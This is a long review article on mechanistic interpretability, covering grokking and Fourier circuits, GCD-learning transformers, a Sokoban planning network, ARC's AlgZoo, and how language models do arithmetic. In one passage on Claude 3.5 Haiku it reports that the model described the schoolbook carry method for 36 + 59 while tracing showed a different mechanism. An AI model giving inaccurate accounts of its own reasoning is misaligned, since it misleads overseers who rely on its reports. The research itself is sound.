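In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the margin theorem to sums of more than two numbers. For sums of four numbers mod 47, the theorem requires 2,944 neurons. They trained a network of exactly that width and found single-frequency neurons that covered every frequency. Grokking weakened as they added more numbers to the sum, which their analysis had predicted.

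*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) used theory to choose an architecture before training. One change forced the transformer's internal activity to have a fixed length, so that only its direction could carry information, which suits points on a circle. Another fixed the attention proportions, because an earlier proof had shown that a plain sum of the inputs is enough for modular addition. Each change removed the delay before generalisation on addition mod 113. Networks with the fixed length were also trained on S5 as a control, because circular representations do not help there. They learned their training pairs perfectly but never generalised. This supports the idea that the structure of the task determines which architecture helps, although the failure on this one control task could have other causes.

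The frequency a neuron learns depends on its random starting weights. For addition modulo an odd number, the 2026 proof shows that every frequency is equally likely, so a wide network of independent neurons should cover them all. None of these proofs explains why networks with a shared embedding learn only a handful, or predicts how many they will learn. McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic estimate gives only a sufficient number.

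For permutations, the theory predicts that more neurons should learn representations of higher dimension, because these start with more strength. Experiments with squared neurons on the permutations of four objects confirmed this, but Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks tended to learn different ones, which the ρ-set account explains better.

There is also no general theory of which tasks a network will learn. Gromov's networks learned multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula. But on a³ + ab² + b (mod 97), their accuracy on pairs withheld from training never rose above 1%, even when they trained on 90% of the table. Gromov did not know how to predict which functions would generalise.

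## Small networks on other tasks, explained and unexplained

Most tasks lack the ready-made mathematics that modular addition and permutations have. Even so, researchers have produced useful descriptions of networks that find common divisors and play a puzzle game. But they have not fully explained a network of just 432 weights that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Common divisors without Euclid

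The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of pairs of numbers up to a million. Unlike the group networks, these transformers received numbers as digits, and Charton tried many number bases.

The textbook method is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. The transformers did something else. Each one learned a list of numbers and answered with the largest number on its list that divides both inputs. In base 2, the list contained the powers of two up to 64. In base 10, it contained 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, together with 5 and 25 times each of these. The rule gives these answers:

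| Inputs | Correct GCD | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 160 and 120 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| 60 and 90 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 and 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The lists reflect what is easy to see in the digits. In base 2, 8 is 1000, which ends in three zeros, and 12 is 1100, which ends in two, so the largest power of two that divides both is 4. A network can therefore find the largest common power of two by counting the zeros at the end of each number. In base 10, the last two digits show whether a number is divisible by 25, but no such shortcut exists for 7.

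Charton tested the rule on 100,000 pairs, with about 1,000 for each GCD from 1 to 100. For about 99.9% of the pairs, the answer depended only on the GCD, even when it was wrong. This pattern would not have been visible from accuracy alone. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a network can score well while recognising very few divisors. The base 10 network answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly but recognised only 13 of the first 100 GCDs.

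With longer training, some networks also learned small primes that do not divide the base. In base 1000, after about 100 epochs without visible progress, accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. Charton compares the method to a sieve because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples. In base 30, one network learned 29 and 31 instead of small primes, which Charton calls counter-intuitive. Both primes have simple digit tests, however. A number in base 30 is divisible by 29 exactly when its digit sum is, as with 9 in base 10, and alternately adding and subtracting the digits gives a similar test for 31.

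Training on more small numbers and more large GCDs raised the best result to 91 of the first 100 GCDs, and the rule still held. The rule failed when Charton made every GCD equally common in training. In base 10, the network gave the same answer for all pairs whose GCD was not divisible by 2 or 5, but that answer was 1, 19, 73, 7 and 13 in five successive epochs. The network could not tell these pairs apart, and no correct answer was more common than the others. In base 1000, the network eventually gave 18 different answers for one such group, and the rule no longer predicted them. That network later learned 95 of the first 100 GCDs, more than any network that followed the rule.

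The GCD rule describes the networks' behaviour well because it is short and predicts their mistakes as well as their correct answers. But Charton studied only inputs and outputs, not the weights. It is still unknown, for example, how the networks test for divisibility by 3 in base 1000.

### Planning in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress but no model of how moves change the board. Earlier studies had found signs that the network plans ahead, such as solving more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move.

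The network has 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that 59 store planned paths. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the path and a "right" channel on the next two. The plan can be read directly from these channels, whereas earlier researchers had trained separate statistical models, called probes, to extract it.

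The network builds and revises its plans in four ways:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue.
3. Walls produce negative values. If a path runs into a wall, these values travel back along it and erase its last few squares, which lets another path take over.
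4. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Computer scientists would recognise this as bidirectional search with a form of backtracking. The network contained parts of a planning program, including a partial model of how moves change the board, which was surprising because nobody had designed or trained it to contain such a program.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the description mainly by intervening on the network. When they stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly selected path channels. Editing the box channels made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases.

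To test backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped plans from being erased in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. The description is therefore less complete for imminent moves, where the researchers think negative values also have other functions.

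The description also led to a less obvious prediction, that the network could be made to choose the longer of two paths. It usually chooses the shorter one, but nothing in its plan appears to measure length. A shorter path tends to connect a box to a target first. To test the prediction, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares, and it chose the longer one.

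Knowing the mechanism also helped them to repair a failure. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, long paths faded before they were complete. Strengthening the relevant weights by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve some levels of up to 40 × 40 squares. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix reports that this made the plans chaotic on one such level.)

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had the same kinds of channels and kernels. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

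### Second place among ten numbers

The Sokoban network has about 800,000 weights in its final stage alone. Yet much smaller networks remain unexplained by the stricter standard of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo* as a challenge to other researchers. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the longest on networks that read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second-largest.

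ARC considers a network explained when someone can use its structure to estimate its accuracy. The estimate should be at least as precise as one from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. This resembles the proofs of accuracy for the S5 networks, except that ARC wants a good estimate instead of a guaranteed minimum. It studied three networks closely:

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
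|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. After the network reads the first number, x, its two neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. After it reads the second number, y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). Only the first is positive when x is smaller, and only the second when y is smaller.

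The trained network with 10 weights is an imperfect version of this. For some inputs, its answer depends on the difference between a multiple of x and a multiple of y. The two multipliers should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated from this mismatch that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by testing would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs.

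ARC reached this result by separately checking each region of inputs where the network acts as a simple weighted sum. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network reads more numbers, so this approach cannot work for the network with 432 weights. For that network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest input. Others track the largest of the numbers that remain when one position is left out. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

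ARC used the idea to build a network of 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. But ARC had explained only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the network it built. A person can therefore understand a good method for the task, and build a better network, without knowing how the trained one works.

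Readers of the challenge have since described more of this network. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reported that the network's internal state moves along a spiral and that the angle on the spiral encodes a position in the sequence. If this is correct, the network stores positions as angles, much as the modular addition networks store numbers. But these findings came mostly from watching the network run, and ARC wants an estimate derived from the weights.

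When ARC announced a later contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, it wrote that such estimates are difficult for trained networks "even for tiny models". The contest therefore starts with networks whose weights are still random. By ARC's standard, the description of the Sokoban network would also be incomplete, because it does not give an estimate of how many levels the network solves. ARC's 432-weight network is therefore not necessarily stranger than the Sokoban one.

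### The same picture from two networks

In AlgZoo, researchers had to build a cleaner version of a network, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained network with one that people had already bred. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose their favourites from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. Over many rounds, visitors bred recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

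Each network produces one picture. It receives the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. A researcher can also plot any single neuron's activity across all points, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with standard layers, then used ordinary training to make a randomly initialized network of the same design reproduce the skull. The two networks produced effectively identical pictures, but their neurons behaved differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons contributed the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed an irregular patchwork, with no clear symmetry before the final layer.

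Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights widened the mouth or closed one eye, but the image remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle things that could share one feature, such as the two sides of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

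Orderly features might still exist as combinations of neurons, as the waves in modular addition often do. Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations with principal component analysis and also changed many weights together in random directions, but the disorder remained. A simple hidden pattern is therefore less likely but still possible, because principal component analysis can miss one, as it may have in the non-circular modular addition networks.

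Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference only partly to the training algorithm. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found the skull, so later networks inherited it. In an earlier experiment, the same evolutionary program produced much larger networks when it was given a fixed picture to match, which suggests that a fixed target matters too. The main comparison also covers only three pictures, and people had selected the bred networks from a huge number of alternatives.

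The result bears on the strongest sense of "alien". The bred network provides a fairly short description of the skull. The trained network's method might still have no short description, even though the picture it produces is familiar. Kumar and colleagues did not establish this, because they judged the network by how its neurons looked and how its picture changed, and did not attempt a full description.

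### Can training produce orderly networks?

Later studies suggest that ordinary training can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred network's sparse wiring, replaced its adjustable weights with random ones and trained it again, and some of the symmetry returned. They also started with a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left its remaining neurons with clearer, more symmetric patterns.

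To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues altered each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The new method scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three, even though they left the same number of weights. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from picture to picture.

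The trained networks may therefore contain a lot of duplication. But Do and colleagues retrained them between rounds, so the experiment does not show that the orderly circuit was already there. The score is also an imperfect measure of order, since it only records whether a picture stays recognisable when a weight changes.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tested whether Picbreeder's human users were essential by rerunning it with AI models choosing the images. The models produced a cruder skull, but varying its weights gave results that the paper calls promising.

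Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed what training rewards. They added a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. The team, which includes two of the researchers behind the original skull comparison, then tried the method on division mod 97. When they combined it with weight decay, the typical transformer grokked in about one-twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, not counting the work of training the second network.

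Ordinary training does not always produce tangled internals. In the modular division experiment, the transformer without the second network also developed highly regular patterns, though it took about 79,000 steps. One plausible reason for the difference is that the modular division network had to answer pairs it had never seen, while the skull network was trained on every point it had to draw and could succeed without using the symmetry.

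### Reverse engineering by AI agents

Finding these descriptions takes a lot of manual work, and researchers have begun to automate some of it. After labelling the first Sokoban network by hand, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program to find the same kinds of channels in four others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) considers a more ambitious approach, in which AI agents explain the circuits.

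Well-known networks may be a poor test of such agents, because an agent that describes the clock algorithm correctly may have recalled a published paper instead of working it out from the weights. AlgZoo is a better test because much of it is unexplained and anyone can check an estimate of a network's accuracy by running the network.

Published successes also cannot show how often reverse engineering works, whether people or agents do it, because failed attempts are less likely to be published. AlgZoo is an exception, since ARC published it partly to draw attention to what it could not explain. Other failures, such as the S5 networks that the ρ-set account does not fit, are known because researchers trained many networks and reported how many did not match their description.

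## Arithmetic inside large language models

The networks described so far each learned one task from data containing only that task. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from an enormous amount of writing, and it learns arithmetic in the process. The addition in its training data is mostly ordinary addition, in which 36 + 59 is 95 and sums don't wrap around. Since 2024, several teams have investigated how such models add, and some report a version of the clock algorithm.

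### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with roughly six to eight billion weights each on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Every number and every answer in these sums is a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activity after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The period is the number of steps before a wave repeats, so a wave of period 10 has the same value at 6, 16 and 26. For numbers up to 99, the activity along one direction also grew roughly linearly with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Their full formula, which they call a generalized helix, combines a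 line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced part of its activity with the formula's values. For example, one could run the model on 12 + 59, replace its activity for 12 with the helix's values for 36, and see how much the logit of 95 rises. The table gives the average rise at the best layer:

| Replacement for the first number's activity | Rise in the right answer's logit |
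|---|---|
| The model's real activity | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine largest principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The nine-term helix did better than nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which shows that the formula cannot fit just any data. Deleting the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the layer's whole activity for that number.

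On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the model probably represents numbers with more than the helix.

### From two helices to a sum

Adding two numbers on a helix means adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, less full turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
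| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

The last column gives the position of 95 on each circle. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J reaches it in four steps:

1. It represents each of the two numbers as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the problem.
3. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
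4. The neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Experiments that altered the model's activity support this outline. At some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activity better than 27 principal components did. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the problems. Replacing those neurons' preactivations with formulas made of a line and waves in a, b and a + b gave about 75% of the performance of the real values.

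The third step remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-sum identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. They call the method the clock because the model ends up with a helix for a + b. That is not enough to tell the clock from the pizza, which also ends with waves in a + b, and they did not measure how GPT-J's scores depend on a − b. "Clock" here therefore names a resemblance in the representation of the numbers and the sum, and the step that gave the clock its name is missing. (Researchers dispute whether even the small networks carry out that step in their attention layers.)

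The account explains an odd pattern in GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that failure to carry a 1 was not the cause. An answer that is off by 10 has exactly the right angle on three of the helix's four circles and is only 36 degrees off on the fourth. The model's scores also rise and fall with a period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers.

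Circles may still be more reliable for addition than a line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, and it explained 99.7% of the variance. When they used the line to add, it was right less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its neurons tend to have several unrelated functions, so the team trained a substitute network that approximates the neurons with 30 million features. These features are artificial neurons that are seldom active and often have a recognisable meaning. The team could then trace which features led to a particular answer.

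For 36 + 59, two main paths ran side by side:

- **Size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate of 92 can be off by anything less than 5 and still lead to the right answer. The second path is addition mod 10, and the model seems to have memorised the results for single digits.

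This division of labour fits the helix quite well. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle of period 100 give the approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes a similar division that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 in a version of GPT-2 trained further on arithmetic. In that model, slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer and fast waves gave the remainders.

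When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of that method. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process that it cannot report. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method, even for a sum this simple.

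The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same component to add last digits in many settings.

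Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The traces describe the substitute network, which differs somewhat from Claude. The method also holds the attention proportions fixed, so the traces don't show why the model brought those two numbers together.

### A bag of heuristics

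In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This bag is a large collection of narrow rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

When the smaller Llama model computes 226 − 68, one neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Many of these neurons raise the score of 158, the correct answer, but no single one determines it.

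About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for that model to do arithmetic. A program sorted 91% of these neurons into types of rule that the researchers had defined by looking at activity patterns. The researchers then switched off the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant types at once reduced accuracy much more.

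In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. The modular addition networks, by contrast, memorised their examples first.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds to sums with remainder 4 after division by 5 as a heuristic, but it could also be part of a wave of period 5. Each neuron in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer also favours many answers, and the correct one stands out only when all the contributions are added together. The disagreement is about whether the rules form a regular system that works for every input. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. They also acknowledge that people chose the types of rule, so they could have missed a pattern that spans many neurons.

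Later work has mostly tried to reconcile the accounts. A small analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which the paper calls preliminary, suggests that the heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly followed the same rules whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or computer code. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model may contain both heuristics and an exact method.

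### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed evidence for a regular system. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The task looks ideal for the clock algorithm, because earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle.

The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating that circle. To show this, the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum needed for the months question, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. When the model wrongly answered which month comes twenty months after October, its activity often still contained the correct sum, 30.

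The sum comes largely from 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together represent the angle of the sum on that group's circle. Each neuron alone looks like a heuristic, but together they form a system much like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

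Feucht and colleagues may also have found part of the missing multiplication. Neurons in Llama models multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, which the neurons in GPT-J cannot do. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took the starting point from one sum and the number to be added from the other. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 took both numbers from each sum, so this does not yet explain how the model adds 6 and 8. The team also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

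The model does represent the months in a circle, but the circle alone does not show how it adds them. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model adds months as a clock does.

### Waves without arithmetic

Periodic number representations are much more common than the ability to use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every language model they examined, including newer ones such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They found the same waves in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

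They then trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million weights, on the same text, and tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its wave of period 10 was larger than the transformer's. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. The team proved that a strong wave is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of classification.

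In another experiment, researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The waves remained, but the last digit could no longer be recovered. The periods of the waves partly reflect the way people write numbers. Networks that learned addition in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues, for concluding from a Fourier spectrum that a network has learned modular structure. The criticism is a little unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who also removed frequencies and checked the network's accuracy, but it is a good reason to treat waves in a language model's embeddings as a clue at most. Interventions like those on GPT-J and Llama show that a model uses the waves for addition. No study of a language model has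 yet given a full account, which would also show how the weights turn two numbers into their sum. The partial accounts concern models released in 2024 or earlier, and larger models may well do something else.

### Modular addition in pictures

Researchers can learn more when they choose the task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. They used handwritten letters from A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of J (9) and T (19), the model had to draw F (5), because 9 + 19 = 28, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 23. The model was deliberately trained to do arithmetic, but its inputs and outputs were pictures instead of symbols.

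When each letter had a single picture, the model grokked and used four frequencies. The researchers looked for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) in the inputs to its neurons, and the angle-sum identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance in the relevant directions. At frequency 1, the two products in the cosine identity had coefficients of 138,910 and −139,849, almost equal in size and opposite in sign, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

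These products were present before the neurons applied their nonlinear function, so the attention layer must have done the multiplying. By that measure, this model is closer to a strict clock than GPT-J is, and perhaps closer than the small transformer Zhong and colleagues used as their example.

With 256 pictures of each letter, the original design no longer generalised, and making it wider did not help. It generalised once the researchers added a layer of neurons, which sorted the pictures by letter, before the attention layer. The model then drew the right letter for 94% of the pairs held out of training.

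Kim and colleagues also interrupted the 50-step drawing process and inserted a partly noisy picture of a wrong letter. Early on, the model could still turn it into the right one, but from step 20 it always finished drawing the wrong letter. At about the same point, the model's activity stopped being concentrated in a few frequencies. Across several moduli and a second set of handwritten characters, the timing of this change predicted when the model would stop correcting errors, which suggests that it works out the sum first and uses the remaining steps to draw the picture.

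## What naming an algorithm shows about alien computation

Between 2023 and 2025, six research teams gave seven names to the methods they found in networks trained on modular addition and permutations:

| Name | Year | Named by | Source of the words | What it claimed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier multiplication | 2023 | Nanda and colleagues | older mathematics | A network adds angles by multiplying waves | Still in use beside the newer name, clock |
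| Clock | 2023 | Zhong and colleagues | everyday image | Attention multiplies the inputs, which adds their angles | Researchers dispute whether any small network does this, but the name has spread to language models |
| Pizza | 2023 | Zhong and colleagues | everyday image | A network averages two points and uses the direction of the midpoint | Yip and colleagues explained the angle-doubling step in 2024; a 2025 survey called the pizza and the clock one algorithm |
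| Group composition via representations | 2023 | Chughtai and colleagues | older mathematics | A network multiplies matrices | Nobody has found the multiplication, but each neuron does belong to one representation |
| Coset circuit | 2023 | Stander and colleagues | older mathematics | A network sorts permutations into blocks | The neurons fit, but the account gave no useful guarantee of accuracy |
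| ρ-set | 2024 | Wu and colleagues | new term built on old notation | Small sets of vectors explain both earlier accounts | It guaranteed high accuracy for about half of the S5 networks |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | 2025 | McCracken and colleagues | older mathematics, loosened | Every network intersects approximate cosets | It fits many networks, partly because it rules out very little |

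### Old words for new methods

Most of these words are much older than neural networks. The Chinese Remainder Theorem grew out of a puzzle in a Chinese mathematical manual from about the third to fifth century. Joseph Fourier published his work on breaking functions into waves in 1822, Évariste Galois was dividing groups into what mathematicians now call cosets by 1832, and Georg Frobenius developed the representation theory of finite groups in the 1890s. The clock and the pizza are everyday objects, and the mathematics behind both is school trigonometry. ρ-set is the closest to a new technical term, but ρ is the usual textbook letter for a representation.

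Researchers have mostly had to work out which existing ideas apply to a network and how the network combines them. That work often continued after the algorithm had a name.

Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm before anyone knew how a typical network carries it out. Trained networks used more complicated circuits than the one the researchers had written down, so they defined the algorithm by the pattern in its scores, which depend on the distance between the two inputs. They justified this choice by proving that any weighted sum of the inputs' sines and cosines that treats the two inputs alike contains a factor that depends on this distance. The name therefore covered a family of circuits. A year later, Yip and colleagues explained how a typical one works.

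Zhong and colleagues also labelled networks that they had not explained. Their list of algorithms for modular addition has three entries: clock, pizza and non-circular. The last label describes only a shape that the embeddings lack. The list gives multiplication as the operation the clock needs and absolute value as the one the pizza needs, but it gives "N/A" for the non-circular networks.

The choice of words can also affect what researchers count as one circuit. Stander and colleagues found neurons in S5 networks that respond to the cosets of a ten-element subgroup, which has the same structure as the symmetries of a pentagon. These neurons belonged to one of the two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. Researchers would therefore count two kinds of circuit if they classified them by representation, but only one if they classified them by coset. Stander and colleagues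 prefer to count one, because the neurons behave identically.

### The case for optimism

Each method in the table looked strange when researchers found it, but within two years somebody had described at least its main parts using existing mathematics. Nanda needed only weeks for the clock. The permutation networks took longest, about 20 months from the paper by Chughtai and colleagues to the ρ-set account. A computation that looks alien may therefore just be one nobody has analysed yet.

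How much we learn from this inference depends on what "alien" means. If it means unfamiliar, the inference is almost true by definition, and if it means unintuitive, whether the inference holds depends on the reader. The inference is most interesting when "alien" has its strongest meaning, which is that a method has no adequate description people can use.

However, the seven names cover fewer than seven cases, because several describe the same kind of network. All seven concern combining group elements, which includes modular addition. Researchers have succeeded repeatedly on one family of tasks, so a general claim about neural networks needs more evidence.

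### The principle of explanatory optimism

Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi, who also worked on the ρ-set account, make such a general claim, the principle of explanatory optimism, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves if it has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and is in a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that humans can understand most of what is important.

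Roughly, a network has implicit explanatory knowledge if it handles new cases because its internal structure reflects regularities in its training data. A network that has only memorised its examples doesn't qualify. An explanatory complexity class would group intelligences that can explain one another, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to later work. Until someone defines the class, a defender of the principle can dismiss any counterexample by placing the network outside it.

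Any universal computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that people might similarly be able to understand any comparable intelligence, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. They compare this to the physicist David Deutsch's view that there are no limits in principle to what people can explain.

But imitating a network is much easier than understanding it. A person could work through the arithmetic of ARC's 432-weight network by hand and get its answer for any ten numbers without learning why that answer is usually right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard good explanations as short descriptions from which a person could reconstruct the facts, but they note that a zip file is also a short description and does not obviously make its contents clearer.

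The weak version needs a way to measure "most", and variance explained has been suggested as one possibility. The dispute over the pizza algorithm shows why that would be risky. Even the clock formula explained most of the variance in the isolated circles of a pizza network. By this measure, researchers could be counted as understanding most of a network's behaviour while being wrong about its method.

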